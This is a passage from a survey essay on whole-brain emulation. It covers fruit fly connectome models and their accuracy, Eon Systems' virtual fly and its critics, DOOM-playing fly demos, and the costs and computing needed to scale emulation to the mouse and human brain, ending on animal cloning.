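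They next used the model to identify neurons that a fly needs in order to drink water. They silenced six of these in living flies, and five made a significant difference. Of five neurons that the model had marked as unnecessary, four proved unnecessary.

All of these tests concern feeding, which was also used to set the model's one free constant. Grooming provides a more independent check. When dust settles on a fly's antennae, touch-sensitive neurons there trigger a sweeping movement of the front legs. Shiu and colleagues stimulated 147 of these neurons in the model and recovered the main cell types that earlier experiments had found in the circuit. Two groups of touch neurons connect to the same cell, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78, but in the model only the first group activated it strongly, which was not obvious from the map. Recordings from living flies showed the same difference.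 The likely reason is that the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the cell, although nobody has tested this in a fly.

### How accurate is 91%?

Shiu and colleagues' paper reports that the model was 91% accurate on the 164 predictions they were able to test. Press accounts disagree about its accuracy. The announcement of a later project, reproduced in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, put it at 95%, and Futurism repeated that number.

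The 95% figure probably comes from the largest single experiment. Shiu and colleagues used light to activate each of 106 cell types in the feeding region of living flies' brains and watched for the proboscis to rise. They compared the results with the model's output when the same cells fired 50 times a second.

| | Proboscis rose in flies | Proboscis did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a rise | 10 | 1 |
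| Model predicted no rise | 4 | 91 |

The model found 10 of the 14 cell types that lift the proboscis and raised one false alarm. It was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but this figure is less informative because most cell types in the region have nothing to do with lifting the proboscis. Answering "no" every time would have been right for 92 types, or 87%. Without this experiment, the paper gives an accuracy of 84% for the remaining predictions, which is the better guide to how the model performs on questions with an uncertain answer.

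The results do not depend on the exact value of the constant for synaptic strength. Changing it by 30% in either direction left overall accuracy at 85% or more. The results depend more on which synapses are treated as excitatory and which as inhibitory. When Shiu and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and false alarms in the 106-type experiment rose from 1% to 16%. In a real fly, glutamate can excite or inhibit, depending on the receiving cell, and nobody can yet predict which across the whole brain.

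Two of the errors seem to come from features of the fly's brain that the model leaves out. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a living fly extend its proboscis, but does nothing in the model. Phantom inhibits a second neuron that appears to inhibit the feeding pathway, so activating it in a fly probably lifts that inhibition. The model has no inhibition to lift, because all its neurons are silent at rest. Another cell type, Usnea, is very important for feeding in flies but hardly matters in the model. When the team disabled a gene that fly cells need to make neuropeptides, and did so only in Usnea, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. Usnea seems to depend on chemical signals that the wiring diagram does not show, as many of the worm's neurons do.

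The fly model did much better than the wiring-based model of the worm, whose predictions were worse than guessing the average, but the two tests were very different. Randi and colleagues tested predictions of the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons all over the worm's head. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested yes-or-no predictions about short pathways from a sense organ to a movement, and they warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. They also expect it to fail where neuromodulators or constant background inhibition are important, and cite the worm results in support. The fly model is good evidence that the wiring of a reflex, plus a rough idea of which connections excite and which inhibit, is enough to predict what sets the reflex off. The model doesn't include memory or changes of mood, so it provides no evidence about them.

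The model passes the 90% threshold for a whole-brain model, but it may not qualify as a minimal brain emulation. A minimal emulation requires diverse cell types, and the model's neurons differ only in their connections and the sign of their output.

Other researchers are more hopeful about the general approach. Sebastian Seung, a Princeton neuroscientist and one of the leaders of FlyWire, describes "an entirely new field, which is connectome-based brain simulation" in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*. The article cites a separate model of the fly's visual system, also from 2024, that accurately predicts which neurons respond to which images. Mineault adds that flies suit this method because their behaviour depends heavily on inherited wiring, whereas learning shapes much more of what a mammal's cortex does.

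### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off itself, and eating. The company said it had "uploaded" a fly brain. In its announcement, it claimed that this was the first whole-brain emulation to close the loop from perception to action, with behaviour driven by "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". Philip Shiu, the lead author of the 2024 model, is Eon's head of engineering.

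A few days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained the construction and described it as an integration of parts that others had already published.

| Part | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Brain | The model of Shiu and colleagues, built on FlyWire |
| Vision | A published model of the fly's motion-detecting pathway |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan |
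| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies, mostly taken over from NeuroMechFly |
| Links between brain and body | Settings that Eon chose by hand |

The program alternates between brain and body in steps of 15 milliseconds. When virtual dust collects on the fly, the program activates touch neurons in the antennae. Activity spreads through the wiring, as it did in the 2024 tests, and reaches the descending neurons for grooming. Their firing starts a controller that moves the legs. Walking works similarly. Two types of descending neuron, DNa01 and DNa02, steer the fly, and a third, oDN1, sets its forward speed. Firing in MN9 makes the fly eat. Eon compares this approach to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine.

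The comparison describes the method fairly, but it also shows how much is missing. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which work in groups, while the virtual fly's body responds to only a handful. The virtual fly also has no nerve cord, which in a real fly turns these signals into coordinated leg movements. Trained controllers do this instead. The vision model runs, but Eon calls its activity "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does. The wiring therefore helps determine when the virtual fly grooms or eats, but has almost no effect on how it moves its legs.

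According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon released the code for its brain model, which was already essentially public from the 2024 paper, but not the code that joins the brain to the body. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes a non-neuroscientist's attempt to rebuild that link, the new part of Eon's work, from the published pieces. He hoped that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons would make the fly walk towards food on its own, but it did not. There is a simple biological explanation, since these neurons are known to inhibit walking so that a fly stops to eat when it finds sugar.

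Specialists objected more to the word "uploaded" than to the engineering. Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at Janelia, argues in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network attached to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. He says that without details of how Eon built its fly, nobody can tell whether it is more accurate than a random network.

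Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) made this point in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a simulated fly body to a network based on the wiring of the roundworm. The body sent sensory signals to the worm network, and a separate artificial network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. They trained this translator by deep reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a program for success over many attempts. The simulated fly learned to walk. Since a worm has no legs, its wiring cannot contain instructions for walking on six legs, so the skill must have come from the training.

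The sphinx does not exactly replicate what Eon did. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join its parts, but Eon's own account describes hand-chosen links and controllers trained by imitation. The criticism of the walking holds in either case, because the controllers could already produce walking before anyone connected a brain model to them. The criticism is weaker for feeding and grooming, because the 2024 paper had already reported the kind of control the critics ask for, at least for feeding, and scrambling the wiring abolished the response.

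Shiu concedes much of this. He told The Transmitter that the virtual fly is "not a full blown copy" of a real one, and that he would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Eon likewise says in its technical post that the result does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour, and that the model lacks learning, hunger, hormones and recent experience, among other things. The company still plans to go on to a mouse.

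### Flies that play computer games

Anyone can download the male map from HHMI Janelia under an open licence. Within days of its publication in *Cell*, programmers were connecting it to computer games. Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, presented a fly in the building game *Minecraft* on 5 September 2026, according to Huxiu's *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026). Alex Wormuth followed with the shooting game *Doom* the next day, and Jessica Paquette with *Super Mario 64* the day after. Others had the fly play *Beat Saber*, a game of slicing blocks in time to music, or trade cryptocurrency.

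Wormuth's project, DOOMFLY, is the most fully described. His program converts each frame of the game into 3,335 brightness signals and 811 colour signals and feeds them to the corresponding light-sensing neurons. Activity spreads through a simulated network of about 166,700 neurons, and the program translates the result into turning, moving or shooting. When the character is hurt, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons called PPL101. This changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections onto a neuron called MBON11, in the part of the brain where real flies learn to associate a smell with punishment.

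This is an attempt to make the network learn roughly as a fly does, which the model of Shiu and colleagues cannot do. So far it has not worked. Playground.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* reports that Wormuth warns there is no evidence of the fly learning to survive longer, and that an earlier version failed tests of simple conditioning. Infobae found that the character was still dying after thousands of rounds. Paquette's Mario jumps about and runs into a wall. She had a language model write the code and said she did it for fun.

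The *Beat Saber* fly looks far more competent, but according to Mineault's essay, its developer acknowledged that the system was overtrained on a single piece of music, makes little use of visual input, and cannot play other tracks. Mineault looked for the demonstrations' source code and concluded that most of those he could examine do not show a full loop from sensation to movement through the fly's wiring.

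He describes two ways in which training can take over. In some projects the programmer leaves the wiring alone and trains a flexible program to read its activity and choose the moves. In the simplest version of such a program, the score for a move is a weighted sum of the activity r_k of many neurons,

score(t) = Σ_k c_k r_k(t)

and training adjusts the weights c_k. If there are more weights than moments at which the player has to act, some set of weights will usually produce the right moves, provided the neurons' activity is varied enough. It makes little difference whether the network underneath is a fly, a worm or random. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory made the same observation about the sphinx: even 300 neurons produce enough variety for a learning program to find something it can use to move the legs.

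In other projects, the programmer uses backpropagation to change the strengths of the connectome's connections until the system plays well, keeping the fly's diagram of which neurons connect. Mineault considers such projects "cool" but says that "the connectome is beside the point". He thinks researchers still have to work out how to get an intact connectome to carry a signal from the senses to useful movement. He also thinks some of the experiments with more realistic learning may yet produce real science.

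Two checks would show how much the wiring contributes to a system's performance. A programmer could repeat the training with the connections shuffled, as Shiu and colleagues did for feeding, and see whether the score drops. The programmer could also test the trained system on a new level or track, a test the *Beat Saber* fly is already known to fail.

### Was the fly uploaded, and could it feel anything?

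Mineault answers no to both questions, writing that "we have not uploaded flies" and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He was responding partly to people who found the demonstrations disturbing. One Reddit user had suggested that programmers were torturing the virtual fly, a natural worry because the system receives a punishment signal every time its character is shot. Participants quoted by Huxiu agree that the virtual fly is not conscious. They describe it as a calculation based on wiring data and human-made rules, but they also see it as proof that circuits from a real animal can be digitised and produce visible behaviour.

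His case against an upload is strong, and even Shiu no longer claims a full copy. In the models, synapse strengths are estimates and all the neurons behave alike, and no one has shown that the models retain anything the original fly had learned.

Whether these models are conscious is a harder question, because no measurement could settle it. People who believe that only living tissue can have experiences will agree with Mineault. Functionalists can agree with him too, because Chalmers's argument assumes replacement neurons that respond exactly as the originals did, and the neurons in these models do not. Stimulating PPL101 in DOOMFLY changes some connection strengths, but no one has shown that the program learns even to avoid being shot. A functionalist would therefore have little reason to call the stimulation pain, though a more faithful model with a working punishment system would be a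 harder case.

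## From mouse cortex to the human brain: what scaling up would take

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fruit fly, and a human has 86 billion. The differences in brain volume are even larger. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the mouse brain at about 500 cubic millimetres, more than 28,000 times the volume of the fly's, although Zanichelli and colleagues put the ratio nearer 10,000. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger than a mouse's. The time a microscope needs to image a brain depends on the volume of tissue, however many neurons it contains.

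### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The best-known attempt to model a mammal's brain began long before anyone had mapped a sizeable piece of one. In 2005 the neuroscientist Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, with a supercomputer from IBM. In a 2009 talk he said that building a human brain was not impossible and that his team could do it in ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose the Human Brain Project, which he helped to found and lead, as a flagship research programme. The project had a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade, and its most publicised promise was to simulate the whole human brain.

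In 2015 Markram and colleagues published their main result, a digital reconstruction of a little under a third of a cubic millimetre of cortex from a two-week-old rat, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. They had measured only a small sample of these cells and connections, so they generated the rest by rule. A program placed neurons of each type at the densities found in real tissue and gave each a branching shape copied from a laboratory specimen. Wherever one neuron's axon passed close enough to a receiving branch of another, the program marked a possible synapse. It then deleted many of these until the totals agreed with experiments. The team divided each neuron into compartments and adjusted its ion channels until it responded to current as real cells in a dish do.

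The simulated tissue reproduced several experimental findings that the team had not fitted it to. Changing the calcium level, for instance, switched the network between synchronised and irregular firing. A later version had 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the model's spontaneous activity was comparable to a living animal's, and silencing selected neurons gave results like those from experiments that silence neurons with light.

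Critics objected to how the project filled gaps in its data. Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist, argued that the method produces wiring that is realistic only in a statistical sense. A page of random letters can have the same letter frequencies as English without containing a sentence, and a cortex wired by averages may likewise lack working circuits. The fruit fly model gives this worry some support, because shuffling its connection strengths abolished the feeding response. The Blue Brain team also filled gaps in the rat data with measurements from mice, and gaps in the data on young animals with measurements from adults. As with models of the worm, a good match with recordings does not show that the model's settings are right.

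The Human Brain Project ran into trouble for other reasons too. In 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists, later joined by hundreds more, signed an open letter complaining that its scope was too narrow and its management poor. A mediation committee largely agreed, and the project replaced its leadership and moved towards brain atlases and shared computing tools. It ended in 2023, after spending about €600 million. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. Its software and methods have influenced later models of mouse cortex, but neither project came close to the simulated human brain that Markram had promised. These failures are weak evidence against copying brains, since neither project had a map of a brain to copy.

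### A cubic millimetre of mouse and one of human

The MICrONS consortium, which a US intelligence research agency set up in 2016, used calcium imaging to record about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a single living mouse, over 14 sessions totalling nearly 20 hours. The researchers then removed a cubic millimetre of the same region, sliced it and photographed it with electron microscopes. The completed map, published in 2025, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software. It covers roughly 0.2% of the mouse's brain, and the images take up more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes).

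Most of this map is still a draft. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* notes that by January 2025 people had corrected the axons of about 1,700 neurons, fewer than 2% of the total. This gave them over 500,000 verified connections, about 0.1% of the synapses in the block. Many axons also come from cells outside the block, so a modeller has to invent the signals they carry.

Even so, researchers have used the MICrONS data to check the kind of rule that Blue Brain relied on. They found that neurons with similar responses to images connect to each other more often than the closeness of their branches would predict. A program that wires neurons together wherever they nearly touch would not reproduce this preference.

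For the human equivalent, Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) imaged about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex removed from a patient during epilepsy surgery, just under a millionth of a human brain. Software found roughly 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses in 1.4 petabytes of images. Experts needed over 3.5 hours to correct the software's reconstruction of each neuron, and the original release included only 104 corrected cells. The dataset shows how some human neurons connect but includes no matching recordings of their activity.

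### Simulations the size of a brain

Supercomputers have already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but none of the largest simulations used a measured map of individual synapses.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Where the wiring came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse visual cortex (Billeh and colleagues, 2020) | 230,000 | Not given here | Statistics from many experiments |
| Whole mouse cortex (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | Maps of links between regions, and statistics |
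| Human-scale cerebellum (Yamazaki and colleagues, 2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Cell densities and rules for connection by distance |
| Human-scale whole brain (Lu and colleagues, 2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | MRI and other brain scans |

Lu and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, ran their network on 14,012 GPUs, the graphics chips also used to train AI models. They took its wiring from scans that divide the human brain into cubes three millimetres wide. Each cube holds nearly two million neurons on average, so the scans could suggest how strongly one cube connects to another but not which of their neurons are connected. Schons adds that the network had about 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity, and each second took up to two minutes to compute.

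Lu and colleagues adjusted the network until its activity resembled fMRI recordings, which measure blood flow as an indirect sign of neural activity. Its activity then correlated with the recordings at 0.75 across the cortex. The network could also predict, to some extent, how people would rate the emotional content of pictures. But fMRI signals average over so many cells that a great many networks could match them. This network has enough neurons for a whole-brain model, but its wiring does not meet the requirement for a minimal emulation.

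The cerebellum simulation ran 578 times slower than real time on Japan's K supercomputer. It imitated a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene, and its main output neurons fired at rates within the range seen in animals. The mouse cortex model of 2025, which a Japanese and American team ran on the supercomputer Fugaku, has far fewer neurons but represents each in more detail. These runs are useful tests of hardware and software, but they provide much less evidence about whether the networks work as brains do.

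The smaller model by Billeh and colleagues has been more informative about biology. It combines about 52,000 detailed neurons with 179,000 simpler ones around them, and responds to films shown to a simulated eye. Billeh and colleagues altered its wiring and compared each version with electrode recordings from mice. Experiments have since supported some of the resulting predictions about cortical connections. A later comparison found that the model did not match recorded currents, and another team corrected this by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas.

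### What a mouse connectome would cost

In 2023, Wellcome, a British charity that funds medical research, published an estimate for mapping a complete mouse brain. As Schons summarises it, imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Human proofreading, or correcting the software's tracing errors, would cost another $7–21 billion. The whole project could take 17 years.

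Proofreading takes so much work because a small error can do great damage. An axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). If the software loses the axon in one image, it splits the neuron in two, and everything beyond the break is no longer assigned to that neuron. If it confuses two axons that touch, it merges two neurons and adds false connections between cells that may not be connected at all. Wellcome estimated that correcting such errors by hand would take about 100,000 person-years, or just under three hours for each of the mouse's neurons at 2,000 working hours a year.

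E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit developing a cheaper method, used Wellcome's figures to argue that proofreading accounts for over 95% of the cost. Its own breakdown also includes about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing neurons with software, which lowers proofreading's share to between 86% and 95%.

Schons now thinks a mouse connectome could take about five years and $100 million, or $1.40 per neuron, compared with about $100 per neuron in recent zebrafish projects. He bases this estimate on expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and automated proofreading.

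#### Expansion microscopy

Light microscopes are cheaper than electron microscopes, but they blur together objects less than about 250 nanometres apart. The thinnest axons are only about 50 nanometres wide. Expansion microscopy solves this by enlarging the tissue. Technicians embed a preserved slice in a gel, anchor its molecules to the gel, soften the tissue and add water. The gel swells evenly and moves the molecules apart without changing their arrangement. After a 16-fold expansion, two points that were 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart, and an ordinary light microscope can separate them.

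Tavakoli and colleagues (2025) used this method, which they call LICONN, to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in six and a half hours. At the same speed, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a whole mouse brain, so 75 microscopes could do it in five years. Expanding the tissue 16-fold in each dimension increases its volume 4,096-fold, so a mouse brain of half a cubic centimetre would become two litres of gel, which would be awkward to handle.

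Expansion also lets technicians label molecules in the same tissue. Tavakoli and colleagues labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and others that reveal gap junctions. Modellers of the fly had to infer which synapses were excitatory and which were inhibitory, so labelled maps could improve models as well as lower costs.

#### Protein barcodes

In barcoding, researchers mark neurons before mapping them. Viruses carry genes for a set of marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron produces a random combination. Coloured antibodies later show which proteins a piece of axon contains. If the axon disappears at a damaged slice, software can search the other side for a piece with the same combination.

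E11 Bio's version, PRISM, uses 18 proteins, which give 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, possible barcodes if each protein is either present or absent. A mouse has far more neurons than that, but two cells with the same barcode can usually be told apart by their positions. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a test on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, in which barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as single-colour labelling. Reaching every neuron is difficult. A virus injected into the bloodstream gets to only 5–20% of brain cells, so researchers would need better viruses, many injections into the brain, or both.

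#### Automated proofreading

In a 2025 preprint, Januszewski and colleagues report that Google's PATHFINDER uses AI to reduce the manual work, increasing proofreading speed 84-fold on high-quality images. It generates many possible ways to join fragments of neurons, and a second model then checks whether each assembled shape looks like a real cell.

Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If this means an hour of a proofreader's time, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years instead of Wellcome's 100,000. At $10 an hour, the rate that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced work, the labour would cost $74 million.

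That would leave only $26 million of Schons's budget for preparing the tissue, imaging it, and storing and processing the data. Wellcome expected imaging alone to cost about ten times as much. Barcodes might cut proofreading costs further, but nobody has yet combined all these methods, and their published tests on mouse tissue covered volumes at least 50,000 times smaller than a mouse brain. The $100 million figure is best understood as a target that depends on everything working at scale. Schons's own team is more cautious elsewhere, in a chart by Zanichelli and colleagues that marks $1 billion as the budget threshold for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one.

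### Microscopes and storage for a human brain

To trace every neuron, researchers need images made of three-dimensional pixels, called voxels, about 10 nanometres wide. A mouse brain contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels of that size. At two bytes per voxel, the images would take up 10¹⁸ bytes, or one exabyte (a billion gigabytes). Images of a human brain of 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes). The world's estimated storage capacity in 2025 was about 16 zettabytes.

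As a rough check, scaling the human cortex sample's 1.4 petabytes up to a whole brain gives about 1.6 zettabytes. Google Research, which worked on that sample with Harvard, expects a human connectome to require as much as a zettabyte and considers this beyond existing technology.

Compression greatly reduces the storage needed. Li and colleagues (2024) reduced electron microscope images to as little as 1/128 of their original size without harming later tracing. At that ratio, a mouse brain would fit into about eight petabytes and a human brain into about 20 exabytes. Large data centres can already hold several exabytes. Coarser voxels would also save space, but with a greater risk of losing thin axons.

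Capturing the images is a harder problem. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, scanning a human brain within a decade at present speeds would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. Advanced ones cost between $500,000 and $10 million each, so the microscopes alone would cost at least $15 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine facilities the size of semiconductor factories. An international group called SYNAPSE is planning a quicker X-ray scan of a whole human brain, but its resolution of 300 nanometres is too coarse to show individual synapses.

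### Running the model

Once researchers have a map, they need a computer that can run it. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that simulating one mouse neuron, including its synapses, takes between 0.3 and 4 million FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The low figure assumes a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, and the high figure a neuron with five compartments and ion channels. For 70 million neurons, the calculation is

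70 million × 0.3 million = 2.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s

70 million × 4 million = 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

The estimate for the mouse is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 0.1 petaFLOP/s. Multiplying the same per-neuron figures by 86 billion neurons gives a first guess for a human.

| | Mouse | Human, using the mouse figures per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Speed | 0.02–0.28 petaFLOP/s | 26–344 petaFLOP/s |
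| Memory | 1–2 terabytes | 1,300–2,600 terabytes |

A single modern GPU is fast enough to run the mouse cortex model, but holding the model in memory takes four to eight GPUs with 288 gigabytes each. The human brain model would need 4,500 to 9,000 of these GPUs for its memory. El Capitan, a US supercomputer that runs at 1,740 petaFLOP/s and has 5,400 terabytes of fast memory, in theory has enough speed and memory for the human model.

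The extension to humans assumes that a human neuron takes as much computing to simulate as a mouse neuron. Most of that computing goes into synapses, and estimates of the number in a human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, or about 1,200 to 11,600 per neuron. The true figures could therefore be well above or below those in the table. The estimate also leaves out the computing needed to find the right settings for the model, as well as neuromodulators, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and long-term changes in synapses. Without those long-term changes, the simulated human could not form new memories.

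It also doesn't allow for the time that chips spend waiting for data. A standard simulation updates every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times a second, and a spike on one chip may affect neurons on thousands of others. Over the past two decades, processors have become roughly three times faster every two years, while the links between chips have become only 1.4 times faster. This helps explain why Lu and colleagues needed 14,000 GPUs and still fell far short of real time.

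One remedy is to update a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If neurons fire four times a second on average, a synapse needs about four updates a second instead of 10,000. This reduces computation less in a densely connected network where many neurons fire at once, and detailed neuron models still need continuous updates. Intel's Hala Point, a machine designed to compute this way, can hold 1.15 billion neurons but only 128 billion synapses, or about 110 per neuron.

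### How much detail is enough?

All these requirements depend on how much of the brain's biology a model must include. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) listed possible levels of detail and estimated the computing speed each would require for a human brain. Each row of the table adds detail to the one above. The table omits two coarser levels and a final quantum level.

| Level | What the model keeps track of | FLOP/s |
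|---|---|---|
| Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking network | Spikes of each neuron and changing states of synapses | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron | 10²² |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ |
| Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and activity of genes | 10²⁶ |
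| Protein complexes | States of groups of joined proteins | 10²⁷ |
| Distribution of complexes | Where those groups are within the cell | 10³⁰ |
| Single molecules | Random behaviour of individual molecules | 10⁴³ |

El Capitan is fast enough to run the spiking network. The next level, electrophysiology, would take more than 5,000 machines of that size, which would cost over $3 trillion at the typical supercomputer price of $600 million. But each level covers a wide range of models. A five-compartment neuron belongs at the electrophysiology level because it has ion channels and voltages, yet by the 2025 figures, simulating a whole human brain of such neurons would take only 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Much of the difference presumably comes from how finely the modeller divides each neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a realistic model might need hundreds of compartments per cell.

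Participants in the workshop behind the roadmap tended to expect emulation to succeed at the spiking level, perhaps with electrical states and chemical concentrations added from the two levels below it. Later evidence is mixed. One spiking formula for all neurons was enough to predict simple fly reflexes, but a model of the worm's synapses misses the signals carried by its peptides. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT who develops AI tools for mapping brains, told the McGovern Institute that scientists have not agreed on what counts as "good enough".

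This uncertainty affects the data as well as the computing. A metabolome-level model needs the concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules throughout the brain, which electron microscope images do not show and faster computers can't supply.

### Recording a brain too large to see through

In principle, researchers could learn how each neuron behaves by recording it in a living animal. This is difficult in a mouse. Brain tissue scatters light, so calcium imaging can distinguish single cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres, and most of the brain lies deeper. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1.4% of those in the brain. Electrodes reach deeper but record far fewer cells. Freely moving mice are even harder to record because they have to carry the microscope on their heads.

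Calcium imaging in humans would require genetically modifying their neurons, and no one does this. Surgeons have instead inserted high-density electrodes during operations and recorded up to about 100 neurons at a time for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that no current or foreseeable technology will record every neuron in a mouse at useful speed, and they expect that complete human recordings will never be possible.

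They propose to work from maps instead, much as Haspel and colleagues hope to do after their work on the worm. Researchers would train a machine-learning model on data from worms, fish and flies to predict a neuron's electrical behaviour from its shape, synapses and proteins. They would then apply the model to a map of a mouse brain, and eventually a human one. The Allen Institute likewise expects that researchers emulating a human brain would have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and molecules.

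Some evidence suggests that a synapse's strength can be inferred from its size. Holler and colleagues (2021) recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses with an electron microscope. Larger synapses were reliably stronger. If that holds across the brain, a wiring map would reveal the strength of connections, one of the most important settings in a model, without any recording. The MICrONS dataset is also useful because it includes both activity and wiring for many of the same cells.

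It is less clear whether such rules carry over from one animal to another. Immer and colleagues (2025) provided an early test in larval zebrafish, which are transparent vertebrates with about 100,000 neurons. They trained a network to predict future activity from a two-hour recording of about 70,000 neurons in one fish. Training it first on two other fish did not improve its predictions. This result is not decisive, because it comes from one attempt and the model used no wiring data, but the plan for mammals requires a much larger jump, from small animals to mice. Human brains also contain cell types and circuits that a fly or a worm lacks, so some measurements of mammalian tissue would be necessary even if the rules did carry over.

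Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial network on 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of mice, and it learned to predict how neurons would respond to new films. Much of what it learned from eight mice also improved predictions for other mice, which shows that knowledge can transfer between individuals of one species, at least in one part of the brain. But the network doesn't use the mouse's wiring, so it is a simulation rather than an emulation.

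The plan also weakens the idea that engineers can copy evolution's design without understanding it. If they can't measure what each neuron in a mammal does, they need a general rule for working it out from structure, and finding that rule is a large part of understanding how neurons work. The rule may take the form of a trained network that nobody can explain, but it still has to be correct.

### Mouse projects under way

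No project has yet begun to trace every neuron in a mouse brain. The largest current efforts aim for about 10 cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health started BRAIN CONNECTS, a five-year, $150 million programme with 11 projects. One, led by Harvard with a $33 million budget, is mapping part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Google Research is a partner and compares the work to the early years of the Human Genome Project, when scientists sequenced a small portion of the genome while improving their methods. Changes in US funding priorities appeared to affect the Harvard project in 2025, though the technical work continued. The Allen Institute leads another project, which is studying a loop of brain regions, including the cortex, and linking cell types to their gene activity.

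In Britain, Wellcome's 2024 grant *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* funds researchers in Cambridge who hope to progress from complete maps of small vertebrates to the mouse. These projects would produce maps, but an emulation would also need the recordings and modelling. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse emulation effort would cost $1 billion or more, at least ten times their lowest figure for a first connectome.

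Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, has nevertheless named a mouse emulation as its next goal. Philip Shiu, who leads its engineering, co-authored the *State of Brain Emulation* survey and discloses in it that he owns shares in the company. Eon built its fly from published parts, but no whole-brain connectome is available for the mouse, and in May 2026 the Allen Institute still described existing mouse models as covering only certain regions. Eon would have to map the mouse connectome itself or wait for someone else to, and then work out how 70 million neurons behave even though nobody can record most of them.

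## Cloned animals and neurons grown in a dish

Modellers of the worm, the fly and the mouse can trace a neuron's connections but mostly have to guess how the cell behaves. Biologists who grow living neurons don't have to guess, because the cells already have working ion channels, peptides and synapses that change with use. A cloned animal has a complete brain made of such cells. A culture in a dish has the cells but not the brain's layout, roughly the reverse of a connectome model.

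### How a laboratory clones an animal

The standard method of cloning an animal is somatic-cell nuclear transfer. A somatic cell is any cell of the body other than an egg or sperm. The method requires one somatic cell from the animal being copied, often a skin cell, and an unfertilised egg from a female of the same species.

1. A technician removes the egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all its DNA.
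2. The technician places the donor's cell against the emptied egg, and an electric pulse fuses the two. The egg now contains the donor's genome.
3. Another pulse or a chemical makes the egg start dividing, as fertilisation normally would.
4. Substances in the egg remove many of the chemical marks that had kept the donor's DNA set up for a skin cell. The embryo can then produce every type of cell, including neurons.
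5. A vet transfers the embryo to a surrogate mother, who carries it to term.

Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. Pigs followed in 2000, but *Assessment of the Growth and Reproductive Performance of Cloned Pietrain Boars* names low efficiency as one reason breeders still rarely use the method. *Successful cloning of an adult breeding boar* reports that the team put 1,187 embryos into four sows. Two became pregnant and gave birth to six piglets, a success rate of 0.5%.

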